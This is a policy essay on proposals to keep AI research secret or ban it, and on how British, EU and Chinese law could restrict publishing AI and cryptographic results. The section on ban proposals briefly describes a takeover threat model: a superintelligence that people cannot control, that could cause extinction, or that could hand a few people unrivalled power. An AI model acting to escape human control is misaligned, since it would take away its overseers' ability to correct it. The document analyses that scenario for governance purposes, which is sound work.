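The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta, which had published the weights of many of its models, fell from 60 to 31. These figures probably exaggerate the decline. The index's criteria changed in 2025, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* explains, and it also covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But the low scores show how little outsiders know about how companies build their models.

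In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, four developers that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points for disclosing how they build their models as the nine other companies. Safety does not easily explain this gap. The four developers' customers may demand more information. Whatever the reason, the other companies could probably disclose more than they do.

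Critics of DeepMind's new rules worry about progress as well as safety. The head of Iris.ai, a European start-up, warned that the rules would stifle innovation. Her company stands to benefit from a richer company's free research, but the transformer supports her point, because Google published it and competitors built an industry on it. That history also explains why Google might not want to give them another such result.

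### Warnings that arrive late

Secrecy can also delay public warnings about a product that people already use. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. It published a simplified six-page version three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). At an international summit the year before, Google had promised to report its models' capabilities and risks publicly. The delay did not prevent misuse, because the preview version was already open to the public.

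OpenAI has reportedly become more guarded about research on how AI could harm the economy. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, citing an article in *Wired*, reports that at least two members of the company's economics team left over the issue. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote to colleagues that the team was turning into the company's propaganda arm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told staff that the company should still discuss "hard subjects" but also had to "build solutions", because it had put AI into the world. His argument is a reason to work on remedies alongside the research, but a weak reason to hold back a forecast of job losses, which gives an attacker nothing to use and might lead a worker to retrain in time.

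## Proposals to ban or classify AI research

When a company such as DeepMind withholds a result, another laboratory can still find the same method and publish it. Since 2024, several writers have proposed rules for everyone who works on advanced AI. Some want governments or laboratories to keep important methods secret, and others want every country to forbid the research.

The main worry behind these proposals is superintelligence, AI that is much better than people at every mental task and that people might be unable to control. The proposals come from a fairly small circle. Aaron Scher of MIRI co-wrote the main legal paper on classifying AI research and MIRI's draft treaty for banning it. He also wrote *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which examines how governments could check compliance with a ban. Because Scher worked on all three texts, their agreement is weak evidence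 that they are right.

### Classification by act of Congress

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, ask which limits on AI American courts would accept. One policy they examine is a federal law, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, that would let certain agencies classify AI research, including work done in companies and universities without government money. Anyone who published a classified method would face penalties like those for publishing other secrets. Research that the agencies did not classify, or later declassified, would be open. Mark and Scher do not specify which methods the agencies should classify.

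Some argue that no existing law would be enough to ban or classify AI research. The Supreme Court now expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. President Biden based his 2023 order on AI partly on the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote that law to secure supplies for national defence, and it gives a president no obvious power to stop a scientist from publishing.

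Ordinary rule-making is also slow. After an agency drafts a significant rule, White House review can take 90 days, public comment another 60 and a second review 90 more, about eight months in all. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure. That would help agencies keep up with the technology, but outsiders would lose their best chance to object that a definition is too broad.

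Mark and Scher call classification "legally robust" in their introduction but later write that it rests on "unsteady footing". Their analysis supports the second description. An order against publishing a method would be a prior restraint, so the government would probably have to show the direct, immediate and irreparable damage that Justice Stewart required in the Pentagon Papers case. In 1979 officials could cite the destruction hydrogen bombs had already caused in tests. Mark and Scher acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and that no clear precedent allows a restraint based on a speculative risk.

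Mark and Scher find a more helpful precedent for limits on releasing models in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let the government stop an organisation from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either planned an imminent attack. The case would give weaker support to a ban on research papers, because the organisation planned to work directly with the groups, whereas a scientist who publishes is addressing everyone.

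### Guarding methods from China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the leading American laboratories to guard their methods much as the government guards weapons designs. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that Chinese spies could easily steal the laboratories' most important ideas. He thought those ideas could be worth as much as a computing cluster ten times larger.

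Aschenbrenner proposed strict security at the leading AI laboratories. Researchers would need clearances and would work in sealed offices, each person would learn only what the job required, and the NSA would test the defences. At first the companies would decide what to protect, but he expected the government to take charge within a few years and move a few hundred core researchers to a secure site. The plan relies on employment conditions, so it could avoid many of the free speech problems of a law against publishing. University research would presumably stay open.

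### A worldwide ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote MIRI's secrecy policy in 2018, want to stop the research altogether. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The book's companion website defends making it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms. It predicts that such a law would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations", and says law enforcement would have to pursue underground research networks as seriously as it pursues people who try to enrich uranium in a garage.

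*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Countries would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations in total and monitor those that use between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

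The draft also restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train AI outside monitored facilities or to evade the limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- more powerful or efficient chip designs

People could keep using existing models and work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, as long as the work did not advance general abilities. A division of the treaty's technical body, with a representative from each member country, would decide which restricted research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. It could also change the definitions.

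Each country would set its own penalties and prevent its citizens from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. The United States and China would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects, track their current employment and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

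### Keeping a method secret or stopping its use

Aschenbrenner wants to keep methods from rivals so that the United States can use them first, while the MIRI draft aims to stop anyone from using them. Classification serves only the first aim, because officials and contractors can still use a classified method. The Atomic Energy Act made American bomb designs secret in 1946, but the government still tested a hydrogen bomb six years later. Mark and Scher hope that classification will reduce the risk of uncontrollable AI as well as keep valuable methods from rivals, but a secret government project could still build an uncontrollable AI.

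Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* calls for an end to large training runs, with "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries". The MIRI draft would also bar governments from conducting prohibited research themselves.

A worldwide ban would also require countries to reveal much of what classification would hide. Chinese inspectors could not confirm that an American company had stopped forbidden work without learning something about what it was doing. If an engineer in Seattle accidentally discovered how to halve the cost of training, the American agency would have to report this to the treaty's research division, where China has a representative. That is reasonable if both countries have stopped, but if China were cheating, the discovery would speed up its forbidden work.

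The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but secretly continued its weapons programme for about two decades, with tens of thousands of workers. The MIRI draft includes inspections, which the convention lacked, but a small AI project would be much easier to hide than the Soviet programme was.

### How long AI methods stay secret

AI developers rarely keep a large lead, so a government that classified one method could not expect to hold competitors back for long. In late 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best models with published weights trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. Scher and colleagues estimated the same year that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Neither figure measures how long a particular method stays secret, because a competitor can match a model's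 performance with a different method or by training on the model's answers.

Progress in algorithms also weakens limits on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. Sixteen H100s would need two years to perform the 10^24 calculations at the draft's upper limit. After 4.2 years of further research, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about a week, while staying below the level at which monitoring begins.

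This is the best argument for restricting research as well as chips. Progress can also come in jumps. The same 2024 work attributes a 7.2-fold saving to the transformer alone, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

Restrictions on research are harder to enforce than limits on large data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, and the MIRI draft would let anyone own twice that many without monitoring. Someone could therefore make useful discoveries on unmonitored chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the discoverer would eventually want a bigger cluster, where inspectors could check the training code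 for unfamiliar methods.

The paper guesses that a credible criminal ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold saving would take about 42 years at 10% of the effort and 420 years at 1%. The real delay would probably be shorter, because large research fields usually contain much duplicated work and the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas. AI systems could shorten it much further. The paper expects them to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any treaty took effect, and people can copy and hide software more easily than they can recruit and hide scientists.

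Secret methods can also leave a laboratory through theft or when employees change jobs. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and software while he was involved with Chinese companies. Most knowledge moves legally, with researchers who change jobs. They may not take documents, but they still remember which experiments failed. California, where most leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and Meta hired several OpenAI researchers in the summer of 2025.

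### What atomic spies gained

The Manhattan Project had far tighter security than any AI company, but Soviet spies still obtained its most valuable design, that of the plutonium bomb. The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to Moscow, although they made up fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees. Two of them supplied the bomb design separately, which reassured Soviet scientists that it was not an American trick.

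The Soviet Union tested a copy of that bomb in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, so espionage saved them perhaps two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts it saved even that much time, because Soviet scientists spent so long checking what the spies sent, but he agrees that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty.

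The stolen design also helped the Soviet Union get around a shortage of material. The United States and its allies had bought up most of the world's high-grade uranium ore, which made a uranium bomb slow and expensive for the Soviet Union to build. The Soviets could make plutonium from poorer ore, and the design their spies had supplied was for a plutonium bomb. In AI, a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips would gain a great deal from a stolen method that needs only a third as many. Export controls on chips therefore work better if the methods stay secret too.

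Spies may find some AI knowledge harder to steal than a bomb design. Good researchers usually learn which ideas are worth trying by working with other good researchers. If AI improves mainly because companies build larger systems, a stolen idea is also worth less to a country without the computers to build them. Simple ideas about algorithms are easier to steal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes them as small pieces of knowledge that are "hard to secure", and expresses doubt that any company's security could withstand a determined state.

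### When a short delay is enough

A secret that lasts only a few months can still prevent harm if defenders use the time, for example to replace a vulnerable cipher. Suppose a new training method makes AI much better at breaking into computers, and software makers need six months to repair the flaws it exposes. Keeping the method from a hostile group for nine months would allow time for the repairs, but three months would not.

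A two-year difference in when the Soviet Union got the bomb may have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared that the United States would intervene. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the new Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the Korean War might have started later or not at all if spies had not helped the Soviet Union get the bomb sooner. Nobody can test that claim, but it helps explain why a government might work hard to protect a secret that it expects to lose eventually.

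Aschenbrenner's argument for secrecy depends on a similar delay. A laboratory that is well ahead can stop to test a dangerous system, while one that is a month ahead may feel that it cannot. A mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman partly supports this argument. When competitors in the model can see one another's progress, the danger is greater if the leader is only slightly ahead. In a later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a large lead can sometimes be more dangerous, because a competitor far behind may cut corners on safety as its only chance of winning. Secrecy also makes it harder for the leader to know that it is ahead, and a leader that does not know this has less reason to slow down.

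A delay of months would do little for MIRI's purpose. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, because they do not know how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence. Temporary secrecy works better for a specific danger that defenders can fix in a known time.

### Deciding which research to forbid

The MIRI draft restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), but nobody knows how to measure that threshold. For example, if a team found a cheaper way to train a model for designing medicines, the same method might also improve a chatbot. The draft permits drug discovery, so the team could describe its work as medical research, while an inspector could reasonably call it an advance in general AI.

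Scher and colleagues would let researchers in such cases ask the treaty's research division for a ruling. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that companies could also register their plans in advance. This would protect the medical team from breaking the law by accident, but the division would still have to predict where a method might lead, which the paper admits is inherently difficult. In 2018, Soares gave the same difficulty as a reason for MIRI's secrecy. If nobody can overcome it, the division will have to either forbid some useful safety research or allow some dangerous work.

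### Safety research and the loss of talent

Company secrecy already makes it hard for outsiders to find mistakes in advanced AI, and classification would shut out everyone without a clearance. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, warns that controls on research "don't go away fast" once they exist. MIRI replies that under a worldwide halt, safety researchers would have years to study existing models without having to keep up with new ones. That is a fair defense of a ban, but it does not apply to Aschenbrenner's plan, under which the most advanced systems would still be developed in secret.

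Background checks could drive away good scientists, and some might take their skills to a rival. In the 1950s the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, after unproven allegations that he was a spy. He then built missiles for China. Better incentives may work where background checks fail. Scher and colleagues cite a centre set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, so they would have less reason to sell their knowledge. A similar programme for AI would cost far more per person, because AI researchers can earn so much elsewhere.

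Even a very effective ban would leave some people willing to break it. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If the law deterred 99.9% of them, about 70 would remain. They would be less dangerous without large computers or colleagues they could safely ask for help, but a hostile government could provide both.

### Abuse of power and free speech

A government that can interview researchers, read their code and approve their papers can also use those powers against critics. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that officials might misuse their proposals for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that controlled a superintelligence could give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power. As safeguards, they suggest narrow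 legal authority, international oversight and published information about how officials use their powers.

Their reply will persuade only someone who thinks superintelligence is a serious possibility. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, criticizes "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress" for relying on thought experiments and unexamined premises. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. That figure comes from surveys and personal estimates, and nobody can check it against past cases. Like Judge Warren's reasoning about the hydrogen bomb article, the argument also has no clear limit on what it could justify.

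A treaty would not remove the constitutional problem, because the Supreme Court has held that an international agreement cannot override the Bill of Rights. An American law against teaching or publishing better training methods would restrict speech because of its content, even if China agreed to pass the same law. Limits on owning chips or running large training jobs would be much easier to defend in court, because they regulate what people do with machines. They would also prevent many new methods from being used at full scale, though papers describing them would remain legal to read.

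## The same powers in Britain, the European Union and China

MIRI's draft treaty would have every country restrict the same AI research, but for now each country applies its own laws. Suppose a company in London, Munich or Hangzhou, using only its own money, finds a practical way to break RSA and wants to publish it. British officials would have trouble stopping the company unless it had applied for a patent or tried to send an unpublished draft abroad. German officials might have a stronger power under their criminal code than under EU law, and Chinese officials could stop the company most easily.

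All three systems require licences for some exports of knowledge, but they differ in what else they use:

| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | To send controlled, unpublished technology abroad | The same, and for codebreaking technology also between member states | To send listed technology abroad; new AI entries are still a draft |
| Duty to report flaws | None for researchers | Manufacturers, for flaws that attackers are already using | Manufacturers, for any flaw in their products, within two days |
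| General secrecy law | Mainly for officials, contractors and people they inform | Left to member states | For everyone, once officials have designated a secret |

### Britain: patents and exports

British officials' clearest power to impose secrecy on private inventors applies to patent applications. Under *Patents Act 1977, Section 22* (1977), the comptroller, who heads the patent office, may forbid publication of anything in an application that fits a minister's description of information whose publication "might be prejudicial to national security". An inventor who disobeys faces up to two years in prison.

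An examiner checks every application against the minister's list, according to *Section 22*, the patent office's guide to the procedure. The inventor has no right of appeal. The minister must reconsider the order within nine months of filing and at least once a year after that, but nobody tells the inventor when this has happened. The inventor may get compensation for hardship if the minister and the Treasury agree to pay it. The list, the UK Patent Office's *Technology Which May Be Subject to Section 22*, states that an invention in a listed field is not automatically subject to an order.

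About 100 British patent applications a year become secret, according to slides from CIPA (2022), the professional body for British patent attorneys. As in America, a mathematician can avoid this by not applying for a patent, and British law does not allow patents on mathematical methods as such.

Section 22 also lets the comptroller act for "the safety of the public" without a list from a minister. This power could cover an AI method that would help criminals but has no military use. Such an order lapses 21 months after the first filing unless the minister confirms it. CIPA describes the power as rarely, if ever, used.

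Export law covers researchers who have not applied for a patent. Britain's control list, like America's, includes tools for breaking encryption and the technology needed to develop them. *Export Control Act 2002, Section 8* (2002) bars ministers from making an export order that restricts ordinary scientific communication or "the making of information generally available to the public", unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than necessary. But the minister decides what is necessary, so the protection depends on how closely a court would examine that decision.

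The British government's guidance, *Export controls applying to academic research*, exempts information already in the public domain and basic scientific research, meaning work that seeks new knowledge without a specific practical aim. Anthropic's lattice theorem would probably qualify as basic research, but a working attack on RSA probably would not, because its purpose is practical.

Under the guidance, research enters the public domain only once the public can read it, so a researcher needs a licence to send a controlled manuscript abroad for peer review, even if she intends to publish it. The American rules exempt such manuscripts. But Britain has no deemed exports. A mathematician in London needs no licence to explain the attack to a Canadian colleague at the next desk, though American law might require one for the same conversation in San Francisco.

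The London company might try to avoid the licence by posting its paper on a public website, since the requirement ends once the paper is published. Imperial College London warns its researchers that publishing controlled technology to get round export controls might be a crime. Its guidance gives a maximum sentence of ten years for export offences. Few researchers would want to risk prosecution to test this, although the government also says it does not aim to vet scientific papers.

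### Britain: official secrets

The Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly covers current and former officials, members of the intelligence services and government contractors. Section 5 extends it to people who receive protected information from them, such as a journalist with a leaked report. The Act does not apply to a private company's own discovery. But if the company joined a secret project with GCHQ, its staff could become contractors under the Act, much as the NSA's proposed small team might come under American classification rules.

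The National Security Act 2023 has a wider definition. Under section 1, "protected information" includes information to which one would reasonably expect access to be restricted for the country's safety, whether or not the government produced or owned it. A practical attack on RSA might well qualify. But the offence also requires a link to a foreign power and a purpose that the person knows, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the United Kingdom. An engineer who secretly gave the attack to a foreign intelligence service could face life in prison, while one who published it openly, with no such link and no intention of helping a foreign state, would probably commit no offence under this section.

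Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, British ministers can also block the sale or licensing of an idea. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its image-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The power applies when someone acquires an asset, and downloading a paper gives the reader no rights in it.

Nobody has publicly identified a case from 2025 or 2026 in which British officials used any of these laws to stop an AI paper. As with American secrecy orders, the lack of public cases is only weak evidence about patents.

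### The European Union: a common licence and national secrets

Regulation 2021/821 sets the EU's rules for exporting dual-use items. Under Article 2, a person exports controlled technology by emailing it outside the Union, describing it over the telephone to someone there or making it available online to people there. Article 3 requires a licence for items in Annex I, the common control list, which includes codebreaking technology. Annex IV lists a few especially sensitive items that need a licence even between member states. These also include codebreaking technology, so the Munich company might need permission to send its unpublished attack to Paris.

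Under a note to Annex I, controls on technology do not apply to information in the public domain, basic scientific research or the minimum information that a patent application requires. The regulation defines public-domain technology as technology that someone has already made available without restrictions on passing it on. As in Britain, it is unclear whether this protects publishing something for the first time. Dutch officials had read similar wording as letting them require a licence for Fouchier's flu paper.

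An EU court might read the licence requirement more narrowly. Article 13 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", and Article 11 protects freedom of expression. Article 52 still allows restrictions that are lawful, necessary and proportionate. A ban on publishing an attack that criminals could use the same day would have a reasonable chance of meeting that test, but it would be much harder to justify stopping publication of a general training method.

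Most AI research matches no obvious entry on the common list. But Article 9 lets a member state add its own controls for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism. France did this in 2024 for some quantum computers and advanced electronics. A government worried about a particular AI method could try this without waiting for the other 26 members, but it would have to describe the method in a public rule, which would alert rivals.

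EU law leaves national security to the member states, and Germany has an unusually broad definition of a state secret. Section 93 of its criminal code covers facts, objects or knowledge that only a limited group can access and that must stay hidden from foreign powers to prevent serious harm to Germany's external security. The government does not have to own the knowledge or classify it, so a privately discovered attack on military encryption could qualify.

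Under section 95, someone who publishes such a secret and so endangers Germany's external security can go to prison for up to five years. This applies only if an official body is keeping the information secret or has caused others to do so. German officials could argue that they had met this condition by asking the Munich company to stay silent. If a court agreed, a request like the one the NSA reportedly made could make publication a crime in Germany, though it would not in America. No reported case has tested this argument on AI research.

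Two other EU laws apply to products rather than research papers. The AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, which resembles what the US Commerce Department did to Fable 5. From 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act was due to require manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are already exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The reporting duty does not stop an independent researcher from publishing the flaw.

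### China's rules on software flaws

China restricts what independent researchers publish about security flaws. The *Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since 1 September 2021, apply to anyone in China who looks for flaws in hardware or software, as well as to manufacturers. Article 7 requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. The rules encourage independent researchers to report flaws to the government but do not require it.

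Article 9 limits publication. A researcher may not:

- publish a flaw before the manufacturer has released a fix, unless the researcher and the manufacturer have assessed the need and reported it to the industry and public security ministries, which evaluate the risk first
- publish a tool made specifically for exploiting a flaw
- publish flaws during major national events without the public security ministry's consent
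- give an unpublished flaw to any organisation or person abroad other than the manufacturer

If the Hangzhou company's AI model found a flaw in PHP, the company could therefore tell PHP's developers but not an American security firm. Much of this matches coordinated disclosure. The main difference is that the government learns of many flaws before users can protect themselves. In 2023 researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported that the industry ministry shared reports of flaws with organisations connected to Chinese intelligence.

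In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a program that millions of computers use to record their activity, and reported it to the program's developers at an American foundation. The next month, according to Chinese press reports, China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

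The rules fit a weakness in a cipher less well. A fast factoring method is not obviously a flaw in any one "network product". If officials decided that every product using RSA had the flaw, no single manufacturer could release the fix that would make publication lawful. The researcher would then have to persuade two ministries to allow publication or wait for the whole country to change its encryption.

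### China's state secrets law and export catalogue

The *Law on Guarding State Secrets*, revised in February 2024, gives Chinese officials a more general power. Article 2 defines a state secret as a matter concerning national security and interests that officials have designated through legal procedures and restricted to a limited group for a limited time. The law's list of subjects includes scientific and technological matters. Its definition lacks the condition that protects most private mathematicians from American classification, which is that the state must have paid for the information or own it.

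The Hangzhou company's result would become secret only once officials designated it. The duty of secrecy would then apply to companies and citizens as well as officials. The company would have little chance of overturning the designation on free speech grounds, because Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute as unconstitutional.

In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the sale of a database on China's oil industry to his American employer. Officials had reportedly classified the database only after he arranged the purchase.

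Since 2001 China has also kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence, as Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* explains. Officials added algorithms in 2020, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies. Six would be banned from export and 17 would require a licence. The additions were still a draft a month later, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

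One proposed ban covers AI that writes and alters malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Companies would need a licence to export AI tools for finding software flaws, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Both restrictions apply to the tools, so they would not automatically cover a flaw or a factoring method that a tool finds.

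The draft would also require a licence for the weights, source code and core training methods of the most advanced models. A model qualifies if its training used at least 10^26 calculations, if it has at least two trillion weights, or if it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or safety. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese models with the most training had used only about a fifth of the 10^26 calculations, but four already exceeded the size threshold. The top-ten test is much vaguer because the draft names no ranking body and rankings often disagree.

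The commerce ministry explained the draft's limits in answers reprinted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. A company that wants to open-source controlled technology would get an automatic licence, which the ministry described as nearly immediate. Foreign customers could also use a restricted model through an app or a paid connection, because the ministry does not consider this an export of the model. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position on Fable 5 in June.

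The exemption for published papers applies to technology that is already public, so, like the British and EU rules, it leaves unclear whether first publication is exempt. A company that expects stricter treatment later has a reason to publish now. ChinaTalk suggests that developers might rush to release large new models before the catalogue becomes final, which would make the draft speed up the spread of some of the technology it is meant to control.

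### Registration and travel limits in 2026

One part of the October announcement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue appears, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or transfer control of it to a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases to this list, which does not include posting a paper. But ChinaTalk notes that the registration form covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. Companies also report the technology's secrecy grade on the form. Registration does not require the ministry's approval, but it lets officials see what companies plan to send abroad before deciding which exports to restrict.

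The rule on foreign owners follows the case of Manus, an AI start-up that moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Chinese authorities later forced the two companies to undo the deal. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* cites a *Financial Times* report that the authorities also barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the investigation.

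The same article, originally from Bloomberg in May 2026, reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel abroad. Previously, some of them only had to report their plans. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), also from Bloomberg, reported that by September the authorities had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain executives. Both articles rely on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not comment on either. It is unclear how many people the limits cover.

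Separate rules on exit bans, in force since 15 September, are public. They let the authorities stop anyone deemed to endanger China's "industrial or technological security" from leaving, according to an Agence France-Presse report in The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

Travel limits can protect knowledge that a licence would miss, such as what a researcher remembers. They do less to stop publication, since a researcher in Hangzhou can post a paper online from there. None of these reports describes officials blocking a particular AI paper, and leading Chinese companies continued to publish model weights while the limits were in force. So far, China has used the measures more to keep people and companies in the country than to keep papers secret.

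### Restrictions stop at the border

A national publication ban can achieve little abroad, as Britain found in the 1980s. In 1986 its courts temporarily barred two newspapers from reporting the claims in Peter Wright's security-service memoir, *Spycatcher*. An American publisher released the book in July 1987, and British travellers brought copies home. The British courts kept the ban in place for more than a year after that. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the ban had been justified before the American publication but not afterwards, because the information was no longer secret.

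A ban on an AI result would have the same weakness. If companies in London, Munich and Hangzhou independently found the RSA attack, a British order would apply only to the London company. The Munich company could publish unless the German government intervened. The Hangzhou company might have to stay silent in public, but the Chinese government could learn the method and use it against British systems whose operators nobody in London was allowed to warn.

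Britain, America and most EU members coordinate some of their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on a common list of arms and dual-use technologies, including codebreaking tools. China is not a member. Each member decides for itself whether to grant an export licence. The list exempts published information and basic research, so it does not commit members to suppressing a paper.
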